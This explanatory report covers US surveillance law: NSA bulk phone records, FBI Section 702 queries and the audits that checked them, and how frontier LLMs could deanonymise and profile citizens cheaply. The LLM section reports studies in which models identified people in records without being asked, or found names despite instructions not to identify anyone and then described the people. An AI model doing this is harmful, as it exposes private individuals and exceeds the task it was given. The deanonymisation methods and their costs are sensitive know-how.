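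The court's rules required an NSA official to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was linked to terrorism before an analyst could search for it. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach slightly over a million numbers (100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000).

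In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that the NSA had been using software in a way that broke the rules every day since the court first approved the collection. The software compared incoming records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the suspicion test. NSA officials said they had believed the restrictions covered only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. A wider review then found a second automated tool that searched the records without the required suspicion.

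Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. For six months he made the NSA ask the court before searching for any number. But he let the collection continue because officials swore it was vital to national security and the court had no independent way to check.

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed classified evidence of the programme's value. It could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Officials also valued the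 records for showing that some foreign plots had no American connection. The board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's phone records.

Three of its five members supported the report's conclusions and two disagreed, according to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The majority also concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, partly because the records had no link to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them. A federal appeals court in New York also ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

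The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the government needed the FISA court's approval to obtain records within two steps of a suspect number. The Act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side and required the government to declassify the court's significant opinions where practicable.

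Even under the narrower system, the NSA received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the records it had received since 2015, because technical irregularities at the phone companies had caused it to receive some records it had no right to hold. It stopped using the programme in early 2019. The privacy board later put the programme's cost at about $100 million and found that it had given the FBI unique information twice. The legal authority for the programme expired in March 2020.

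### How each reform held up

Bush's order bypassed the FISA court, and government lawyers later persuaded the court to read FISA's provisions on individual phones and business records as permission for bulk collection. FISA worked better for its original purpose, since a president could no longer lawfully wiretap a political opponent in the United States on his own authority. Even there, it mattered that no opposing lawyer challenged the government's applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

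The intelligence committees received little information about Stellar Wind. The White House briefed four of their members in October 2001. The NSA gave members and staff only 17 briefings before the press reported on the programme in December 2005, then 32 in the following thirteen months. Hayden told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had ever suggested stopping the programme, but this is weak evidence of consent. Gonzales testified that congressional leaders had agreed in March 2004 that it should continue, and three of those present then publicly denied this.

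The committees knew more about the phone records, but secrecy kept them from using what they knew. In 2011 Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but could not say why. In March 2013 he publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

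Later Attorneys General openly loosened the FBI guidelines. In 2002 Ashcroft let agents attend public events to look for terrorists even when they had no evidence of a crime. The 2008 version allowed "assessments", which agents may open without any particular factual basis, but not solely because of someone's speech, religion or ethnicity. Levi's standard was probably effective while it lasted, but it did not apply to the NSA, so it could not have stopped Stellar Wind.

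Executive Order 12333 could not bind the president who was supposed to enforce it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed that Justice Department lawyers had secretly advised that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. Anyone reading the published order therefore could not tell whether it still applied.

The Privacy Act had little effect in any of the three cases, mainly because of its exemptions and because it does not cover most data that private companies hold. It has also provided weak protection for ordinary government records. In 2025 Salvaggio described how the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, gained access across agencies to personal data that the Act was meant to keep separate. Judge Kollar-Kotelly, hearing a challenge over Treasury records, declined to block access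 because an increased risk of a leak was not enough to justify doing so.

### Did the system correct itself?

Defenders of the system can point out that insiders intervened several times. Justice Department lawyers confronted the president in 2004, and the government itself reported the 2009 violations to the court. Neither the privacy board nor the NSA's inspector general found deliberate abuse of the kind the FBI had committed against Martin Luther King. Michael Feinberg, a former FBI agent, suggests in his podcast with colleagues that the years from 1978 to September 2001 were "a pretty good run" for civil liberties. Guariglia agrees that those years were less extreme than the periods before and after, but points to the infiltration of environmental and anti-apartheid groups and to the surveillance infrastructure already in place by 2001.

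Critics reply that correction usually had to wait for a leak. The dates partly support them.

| Surveillance | Began | What prompted the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness | 2002 | Public criticism of an unclassified project | Congress ended it in 2003, but parts moved to intelligence agencies |
| Internet metadata, on the president's order | 2001 | Objections from Justice Department lawyers | Stopped in March 2004, resumed under a court order in July |
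| International calls and emails | 2001 | Press reports in 2005, and legal work that may have begun earlier | Moved under court orders by February 2007 |
| Internet metadata, under a court order | 2004 | The NSA's view that its value was limited | Ended in 2011 |
| Phone records in bulk | 2001 | Snowden's leak in 2013 | Ended in November 2015 |
| Phone records under the 2015 law | 2015 | Errors in the data and little intelligence value | Deleted in 2018, stopped in 2019 |

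Insiders did end two programmes without a leak, but both had produced little of value and caused repeated compliance problems. They were much less successful at challenging a programme the agencies wanted to keep. FISA court judges renewed the phone-records order more than 30 times before the public knew about it, and the privacy board's finding that the programme had made no concrete difference came only after Snowden's disclosures.

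A leak did not guarantee tighter limits either. After the *New York Times* exposed the warrantless interception of international calls and emails, Congress responded in 2008 with the law that created Section 702. The inspectors general concluded that this law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had authorised in the part of the programme he acknowledged.

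## What do the FBI's searches of Section 702 data show about which rules work?

FBI staff can search messages collected under Section 702 using an American's name. These searches are the best-measured test of a surveillance safeguard in the United States. Justice Department lawyers audit them, the FISA court has ruled on them repeatedly, and the government has published totals going back to December 2019. The FBI also changed its rules several times in those years, so researchers can see what happened after each change.

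### From certification to query

When the FISA court reviews the yearly certifications, it looks at the agencies' record of violations as well as the text of their procedures. Analysts then choose the foreign targets without individual court orders.

The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. ODNI counts two addresses as two targets unless it knows that the same person uses both, so the number of people may be somewhat lower.

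The FBI's 3 per cent share of Section 702 targets is limited to those relevant to a full national security investigation it has already opened. Its staff cannot search the data other agencies hold. For years, many FBI staff misunderstood or ignored the standard that a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

Auditors found few problems in the early years of Section 702. Violations began to climb in about 2016, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many came from "batch jobs", a function that ran a long list of search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper queries. Staff used it, for example, to check whole groups of people for derogatory information without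 considering whether each name met the standard for a search.

In October 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center required a written explanation for a query about a US person, but the FBI did not. The FBI responded in 2019 with new training and a screen that prompted staff for a reason, which they could pick from a drop-down menu.

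The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported improper queries about:

- people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020, in a batch job
- people suspected of involvement in the breach of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, also in batch jobs
- members of Congress.

In each case, staff lacked specific facts suggesting that the query would return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime (at the time, the FBI could search for either). The auditors also found over 60,000 mislabelled queries in 2021. More than 90 per cent of these concerned Americans but were labelled as concerning foreigners, which meant they could escape the extra protections for Americans.

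In September 2021, the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". Since 2018, the law had required the FBI to get a court order before opening the results of certain queries meant only to find evidence of a crime, but the FBI had never applied for one. The Justice Department reported that the FBI had run no such queries about Americans in a three-month period. The court wrote that this "strains credulity", the phrase Judge Walton had used about the NSA's alert list twelve years earlier.

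The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, repeats that conclusion, though the board had too few members to vote on it. The argument is sound on that point, since the queries about protesters and donors could return only material collected from foreign targets. But the FBI still searched for thousands of people because of their politics or their arrest at a protest, without a reason to suspect each of them of any foreign connection.

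### The yearly counts

The figures below come from ODNI. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year to November | FBI queries about US persons | Changes to the rules during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None of the main changes |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve politically sensitive queries |
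| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated violations; lawyers approve all batches; reasons required before the query runs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval for every query about a US person |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI starts to record searches made with a filtering tool |

The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, presents this as a 94 per cent drop from 2022 to 2025. Measured from 2020, the drop is 99 per cent.

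The totals count search terms, not people, so an American whom the FBI looks up by name, passport number and two email addresses adds four. Since the report it published in 2023, ODNI has counted each term once, however often staff use it, and it restated the figures for 2020 and 2021 on the same basis. Batch jobs can raise the total, because if one term in a batch of 50 relates to a US person, the FBI's system counts all 50.

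The 2021 peak is also misleading, because most of that year's increase came from batch jobs in one investigation into foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure. A better starting point is 2020, and from then to 2022 the count fell by 86 per cent.

### Which changes worked

The FBI made three of its main changes within a few months in 2021, and the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each. The evidence is strongest for the change to the default search setting. Until the summer of 2021, staff who searched several FBI databases at once also searched Section 702 data unless they chose to leave it out. The FBI had designed its systems that way so that staff would not miss threats. As a result, many of the staff who broke the rules did not know they were searching this data.

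After the change, FBI staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. The FISA court compared the next three months with a three-month period earlier in the year and found a "precipitous decline" in queries about Americans. It wrote that the new default was the "only apparent explanation".

Requiring lawyers to approve batch jobs also produced clear results. Auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI extended the requirement to batches of any size in September 2023, auditors found only two batch queries that failed the legal standard. Staff also ran fewer batch jobs, down from 51 in the spring of 2022 to five in the spring of 2025.

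The effect of written reasons is harder to isolate. The share of audited queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent in the year after April 2024. Having to explain a query probably made staff think about whether it was lawful, and it gave auditors something to check. In 2019, staff had picked a reason from a drop-down menu, but the court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. Even after staff had to write their own reasons, some found ways to read the results without entering any, until the FBI changed the system to prompt for a reason before running the query.

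There is less evidence that training works. The inspector general thinks it helped, but new training in 2019 did not prevent the later queries about protesters and donors. The FBI has rarely used penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, it reviewed more than 800 matters under its new disciplinary procedures, found six employees negligent, and referred one other for possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

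The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote many of these changes into law, which Congress had never done with the Levi guidelines. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every query about a US person, except in emergencies, and the FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval. The act banned most queries aimed solely at finding evidence of a crime and ordered the Justice Department to audit every query that the FBI labels as about a US person. It also widened collection by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence and by extending the duty to help with surveillance to more kinds of companies.

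In the law's first year, the auditors examined 9,089 queries about US persons, including repeats, and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the search was too broad, and 18 because staff did not have enough facts to justify the query. That is a large improvement on 2021, though the inspector general relied on the auditors' judgements and did not re-examine individual queries.

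Outsiders cannot tell how strict the FBI's deputy director is about politically sensitive queries, because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. Since 2022 the deputy director has had to approve any query about a politician, candidate, political organisation or journalist. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had refused several, some because the FBI could get the information less intrusively.

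Sensitive queries, which also include those about religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The inspector general's review found none that failed the legal standard, but it ended in April 2025, so it did not cover most of that year.

### Searches that left no record

The auditors do not have their own access to the FBI's query systems. They work from logs that the FBI sends them each week, so they cannot see searches that the systems do not log.

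Around August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of such a gap, a "participants filter" in the FBI's main system. An agent looking at a foreign target's account could open a list of the people in contact with it, pick one and read that person's messages. In the earlier example, an agent reading Tarik's email could have picked Ruth from the list without typing her address.

The FBI had not treated using the filter as a query, so its system did not require a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and it kept no record. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using the filter was a query under the law. They thought that "most, but not necessarily all" of these searches would have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed a search that staff had already made, but they could not check this without records. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and brought it back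 later that year, after changing the system to log each use and show users the standard questions.

The problem came up again on 17 March 2026, when a FISA court judge renewed the programme for a year but objected to filtering tools that agencies had built for their analysts. The *New York Times* revealed the classified ruling on 9 April, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation, which also relied on the *Times*, reported that the judge barred the agencies from using such filters to examine the messages of particular people who had been in contact with targets.

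The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on Section 702, says the FBI's tool is similar to the one the bureau had switched off. Citing press reports, it adds that the NSA and the CIA were using such tools and that the Justice Department had apparently accepted the FBI's tool. These accounts all depend on reporting about an opinion that was still secret in April, so the number of searches and the agencies' legal arguments remain unclear.

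### How much of the fall is better behaviour?

Critics say the filters make the official figures unreliable. In testimony in January 2026, the Brennan Center (2026) pointed out that nobody knows how many searches FBI staff made with the first filter or how many of those searches broke the rules. After the March ruling, it argued in a fact sheet that the published totals for 2024 and 2025 are too low. Demand Progress, a campaign group, complained that the government had not kept an audit trail.

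They are right about the totals, and the high compliance rate has the same weakness because it covers only logged queries. But the filters are unlikely to explain the whole fall. A filter works only on messages from targets whose accounts an agent is already examining, so it could not replace a batch search on 19,000 donors. The early fall also came right after the default changed, which stopped searches that staff had never meant to run.

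The later drop, from 57,094 queries in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, is harder to interpret. During 2024, ordinary queries about Americans began to require a lawyer's approval, while using the filter still required nothing. Without the missing logs, we can't tell whether staff turned to the filter to avoid the paperwork or had used it just as often in earlier years, in which case those years' totals are too low as well.

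Staff may also have stopped running queries that were lawful and useful. FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very concerned about missed threats. They blamed the long approval form, repeated questions from auditors and fear of what some staff called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who run queries said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied the causes. Many queries return nothing, which makes the paperwork harder to justify to a busy agent. A lower count therefore means less intrusion by this route, but we can't tell from it whether the searches the FBI dropped were the ones it should have dropped.

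The filter came to light because outsiders were monitoring how FBI staff used the system. The FBI's own audit office had three employees and three contractors on its national security team at the time of the review, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In 2025 the FBI abolished the job of the senior official who ran the office. The rules also depended on what counts as a query, which becomes a bigger problem when software can pick out Americans without anyone entering a name.

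### The lapse in June 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until 20 April 2026. Congress put off the deadline, then let the law lapse on 12 June, though collection continues under the court's March approval.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore and extend the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Supporters wanted to put the extension in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) describes Democrats who backed this route even though their party's incoming majority would probably reform the programme.

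Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups urged Congress to keep the extension out of any must-pass bill. Opponents also want searches for Americans to require a warrant, an issue that has reached the courts in the case covered by the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). On 18 November it was still undecided whether the defence bill would include the extension, and by 4 December Congress had not restored the law.

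The government's case for renewal rests on the value of the intelligence. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA. That figure is good evidence for collecting foreigners' messages, but we can learn little from it about the FBI's searches for Americans. The privacy board's staff say those searches have helped stop threats to life and infrastructure, but their public summary gives no count.

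The lapse does not immediately remove the limits on FBI queries, because the new default, the written reasons and the lawyers' approval are part of the procedures that the FISA court approves with each certification. The duty to audit every query about a US person is less secure. Under the 2024 law as passed, it was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the Justice Department to continue the audits regardless.

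## What do frontier models add to a government's power to watch its citizens?

The FBI's limits on searching for Americans mostly take effect when someone enters a name, an address or another identifier. A frontier model can find a person from much vaguer clues, and can repeat the search for everyone in a database. It can read ordinary text in bulk, link records that have no name or number in common, infer traits that people have not disclosed, and search by meaning. Skilled investigators could already do this for a few people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) argues that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind today's frontier models, threaten privacy mainly by making the work cheap.

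### Reading ordinary text

Analysts had to sort information into categories such as name and phone number before older surveillance software could use it, as Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. An LLM can work directly from emails, transcripts and social media posts.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2025) tested how much a stranger could learn about someone from their online posts. Its system, AutoProfiler, uses four AI agents: one plans the work, one fetches a person's posts, one extracts personal details, and one resolves contradictions. It inferred an average of 86 details about each of 250 Reddit users. In an example modelled on real posts, a user's worry about fitting into a small sports car reveals something about their height.

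The researchers measured accuracy on 220 Twitter users whose details they could look up. Between 82 and 91 per cent of the inferred details were right, depending on the model and the group of users. Profiling one person with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a human profiler needed about an hour. At that price, profiling all 300,000 people in the index of the CIA's Operation CHAOS would cost $177,000.

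GPT-4 graded the answers about the public figures in the sample using what it had learned in training, which is a weak check. But the researchers verified the answers about the academics and PhD students by hand, and accuracy was no lower for that group. The method works less well on people who post little.

### Linking records with no name in common

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called FALCON-SA, from the data company Palantir, to connect people across government and commercial databases. Tools like this typically rely on a shared identifier, such as a phone number. An LLM can instead compare what people say about their work, home and interests.

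Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts. The users had all linked to their own LinkedIn pages, but the researchers gave the agent a summary of each user's posts with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

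The team also ran the search in reverse, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system's confidence threshold high enough for 99 per cent of its matches to be right, it found 45 per cent of the people, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method.

These people had made no secret of who they were, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide, as the researchers acknowledge. Their system did much worse when it had only Reddit users' opinions of films to go on, and people who wrote a lot were much easier to trace. With nine in ten of its matches correct, it linked 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

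In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person with a public web page. The five best of fifteen set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Three open-weight models could also name 15 to 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

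A model may link records about the same person even if nobody asks it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two small tables of records with one person in common. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77 per cent of cases, o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's figure to 7 per cent but made it slightly worse at the task.

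The same team re-created two well-known privacy failures. In the first, they gave the models two of a customer's film ratings, slightly altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix records matched. GPT-5 was right 79 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 was right 53 per cent of the time, about the same as the older method. The second used anonymous search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The team gave an AI agent 40 histories chosen because they were rich in clues, and confirmed 10 of its identifications from public evidence.

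### Inferring political views

People reveal their politics in conversations about other things. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to label people as Republicans or Democrats from their posts. The posts came from 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

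The researchers scored the models on a scale where guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. From posts on non-political subjects, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org. It judged each text separately and relied on the ones it was surest about. Scores from a single text were lower, at around 0.6. Posts about religion, economics and health revealed more than posts about sport or fashion, and mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift also helped.

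This was an easy version of the task, because everyone belonged to one of two camps and the Reddit users were committed partisans. A real population includes many people with mixed views or no interest in politics, so accuracy would probably be lower. But both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones are now available. Even moderate accuracy could be enough for an official who wants a list of likely opponents and does not mind including some people by mistake.

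### Searching by meaning

A keyword search for "protest" misses a message that says "bring water and meet at the statehouse at noon". To search by meaning, software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so the software can find the messages closest in meaning to a question even if they share no words with it.

Embeddings are fast but imprecise. In the LinkedIn experiment, Lermen and colleagues used them to narrow 89,000 accounts to the 100 closest, and a model then read those 100 and picked the best match. At 99 per cent accuracy, the system found 45 per cent of the people this way, compared with 4 per cent using embeddings alone.

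An official could therefore start with a description and ask for everyone who fits it. Patel's examples are asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. In the 1960s the FBI and the Army needed informants and agents at meetings to answer questions like these.

### The cost of reading a million people's messages

The following hypothetical example illustrates the cost. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a million people each write 2,500 tokens of emails, messages and posts a day (nearly 1,900 words), which adds up to about 0.9 trillion tokens a year. Suppose also that a model reads all of it and writes a 100-token note on each person every day.

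Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks AI prices, gives the list prices for three OpenAI models as of November.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | One million people for a year | 260 million adults for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $110,000 | $28 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $2.2 million | $570 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $8.8 million | $2.3 billion |

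Reading everything the million people wrote would take nearly 16,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year. With weekends off, it would take about 22,000. If each earned $50,000 a year, their pay alone would come to $1.1 billion a year.

The table leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the messages and acting on the results. OpenAI adds 10 per cent for access that meets the federal government's cloud security standard. Willison warns that list prices can mislead, because some models generate far more text than others when reasoning through the same problem. Long reasoning about every message could multiply the bill. An agency would more likely have a cheap model read everything and pass the interesting cases to a better one, as Lermen and colleagues did to save money.

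Prices are also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a cheaper model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

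If that rate held for another year, the job that costs $8.8 million with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost less than $700,000. Nobody has measured the trend for surveillance tasks, and it varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold and 24-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems. Even if the cost of reading fell no further, it would not stop an agency with a budget in the billions. The agency's access to the messages and the number of staff available to follow up the results would limit it more.

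### Why screening everyone produces so many false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of the 260 million adults in the United States are planning serious violence, and a model screens them all. It catches 99 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they assume more accuracy than a real model would likely have.

The model would catch 990 of the 1,000, but it would also flag about 2.6 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 2,600 would be correct. If an investigator spent one working day on each flag, clearing the list would take 10,000 investigators working for a year. A second test of the same quality would reduce the false flags to about 26,000, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, and two models would probably both misinterpret the same angry joke.

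An agency could set the system to flag only high-confidence cases and accept that it will miss many others. This can work for identifying people. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could still find at least 9 per cent of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches it reported would be correct.

Investigators can check an identification by comparing the person's job or home town with the posts, but they have no similar check for a prediction of violence. As Patel points out in Just Security, if a person flagged by a model never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. An agency therefore has no reliable way to measure its own error rate, such as the 1 per cent in the illustration.

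Setting a high threshold also requires a model that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Patel cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Wen and Li found that recent models did better at this when identifying people. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the names proposed with confidence.

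That reliability can disappear when conditions change. In the same experiment, the share of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's answers given with confidence rose from 15 per cent with web search to 60 per cent without it, while the accuracy of its most confident answers fell from 99 per cent to 55 per cent. An agency that tested the model with web access and then ran it on a closed classified network could be badly misled.

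The people who are supposed to catch such mistakes may miss them. Research on "automation bias" suggests that people tend to accept a computer's output too readily, and Patel expects intelligence analysts to do the same, because LLMs express weak conclusions in prose that sounds confident and well reasoned. Analysts may also fear being blamed for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. Patel's evidence is indirect. It shows a likely risk but does not measure the effect inside the agencies. Someone wrongly flagged could have an immigration application denied, face extra checks at the border or be put on a watch list, which is very hard to challenge.

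### Do the rules on retention, masking and searches still work?

Patel argues that LLMs weaken the minimisation rules on how long agencies may keep Americans' messages, when staff may search them and when agencies may reveal names. How far this is true depends on what an agency lets the system access and do.

**Retention.** Agencies can keep unreviewed messages past the usual five years if a senior official finds in writing that they serve a foreign intelligence purpose. A model could write thousands of justifications for keeping messages, too many for an official to examine properly. Analysts might also keep more material in the hope that a model will find something in it later.

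An agency could avoid the flood of justifications by requiring a person to write each one. It could even use a model to delete more irrelevant material. NSA staff cannot discard an irrelevant email that nobody has opened, but a model could read Ruth Keller's message about pump seals and her daughter's operation on the day it arrived, and mark the family news for deletion. The drawback is that software would have read every stored message. The rules would also have to cover anything the model produced from the email, because deleting the original achieves little if a summary or an embedding of it remains.

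Patel warns that a model could work out a masked name from the rest of an intelligence report, so there would be no unmasking request to review.

The experiments support this worry. Wen and Li used standard software to remove the names of people, places and organisations from 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had previously identified. At least one model could still name the person in 85 per cent of them, using details such as job descriptions, projects and dates. But these people had a public presence, and a report that mentions Ruth only as "a named U.S. person" who advised on pump seals gives a model much less information.

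The risk is greater if the model can also search the web or the agency's raw files, which contain Ruth's name. Cutting off that access helps, but a model may still recognise well-known people from its training. More thorough masking also helps. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find the phrases that gave people away. When they removed those phrases, the average success rate for identification was 35 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under standard masking. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a rewriting method that aims to hide identities while keeping the useful content. In an intelligence report, however, the details that identify someone may be the ones the reader needs.

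In Wen and Li's test, telling the model not to identify anyone reduced the average success rate from 75 to 22 per cent, but that drop overstates the protection. In 37 per cent of the cases where the model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. Many of the answers also described the person in enough detail for a reader to find them.

An LLM can find a protest's organiser without anyone entering a name or address, and it can write and refine its own searches. Patel concludes that a model can get around limits on access to particular Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information".

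This is the most serious of the three problems, because the FBI has already had a version of it with the participants filter, whose use it did not at first log. Justice Department lawyers decided that using the filter was a query, and they could decide the same about an AI search that singles out Americans. But a rule that depends on what a person types would still miss most of what an AI agent does. The rule would work better if it applied whenever a system returned information about an American, however the system found it. Software would then have to recognise Americans in the results, which is difficult because even analysts often do not know who uses an address.

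The rules are looser for data that agencies collect under Executive Order 12333. The FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for information about Americans, only a general requirement that its activities have a valid purpose. It could therefore use AI for these searches without bypassing any specific search rules.

Patel adds that intelligence reports must show where each claim comes from, and doubts that an LLM can meet this standard because it draws on patterns across all its training data. This objection holds for a model that answers from its training data alone, but an AI agent that searches stored messages can quote the ones it relied on, and an analyst can open them. Patel acknowledges that systems can cite documents this way but calls them unproven for intelligence work. Even with citations, an analyst could not easily check whether the system had missed relevant messages.

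### What the public record shows about US agencies

The firmest evidence comes from official documents, most of which concern immigration. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI uses includes a Palantir service that uses an LLM to summarise and translate tips the public sends to ICE. These tips can name citizens as well as foreigners. In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help the agency choose whom to arrest and track who has left the country. The contract is good evidence of what ICE ordered, but not of how well the system works or how often it picks out the wrong person.

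Reporters have described more than the agencies have announced. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, another Palantir tool for ICE. It shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current.

In June 2025 the State Department told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public so that officials could examine them. Official sources document the use of AI less fully, but Axios had reported in March that the department planned AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts to look for apparent support for Hamas. Although student visa holders are not US persons, the people who reply to their posts often are.

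The government has also begun to remove barriers between its databases. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give designated officials access to unclassified records across the government, citing the need to find waste and fraud. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that the administration had expanded Palantir's work in several agencies, which could make it easier to combine Americans' records. Palantir rejected the report and said it does not collect data to surveil Americans unlawfully. Neither the order nor the press report proves that a single database of all Americans exists, but an AI agent would not need one if it could search each agency's records in turn.

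Much less is public about the military and the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. According to press reports that Patel cites, military units have bought phone location data, some of it from a Muslim prayer app, and the Defense Intelligence Agency receives such data on devices inside the United States. The Pentagon confirms that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. No public document shows that it has run a frontier model on these records.

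According to Patel, the NSA was already using advanced software in 2013 to search and analyse messages intercepted under Section 702. Congress has not set rules for using AI on these messages, and if the FISA court has considered the question, its analysis is still classified.

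## What does current law leave open?

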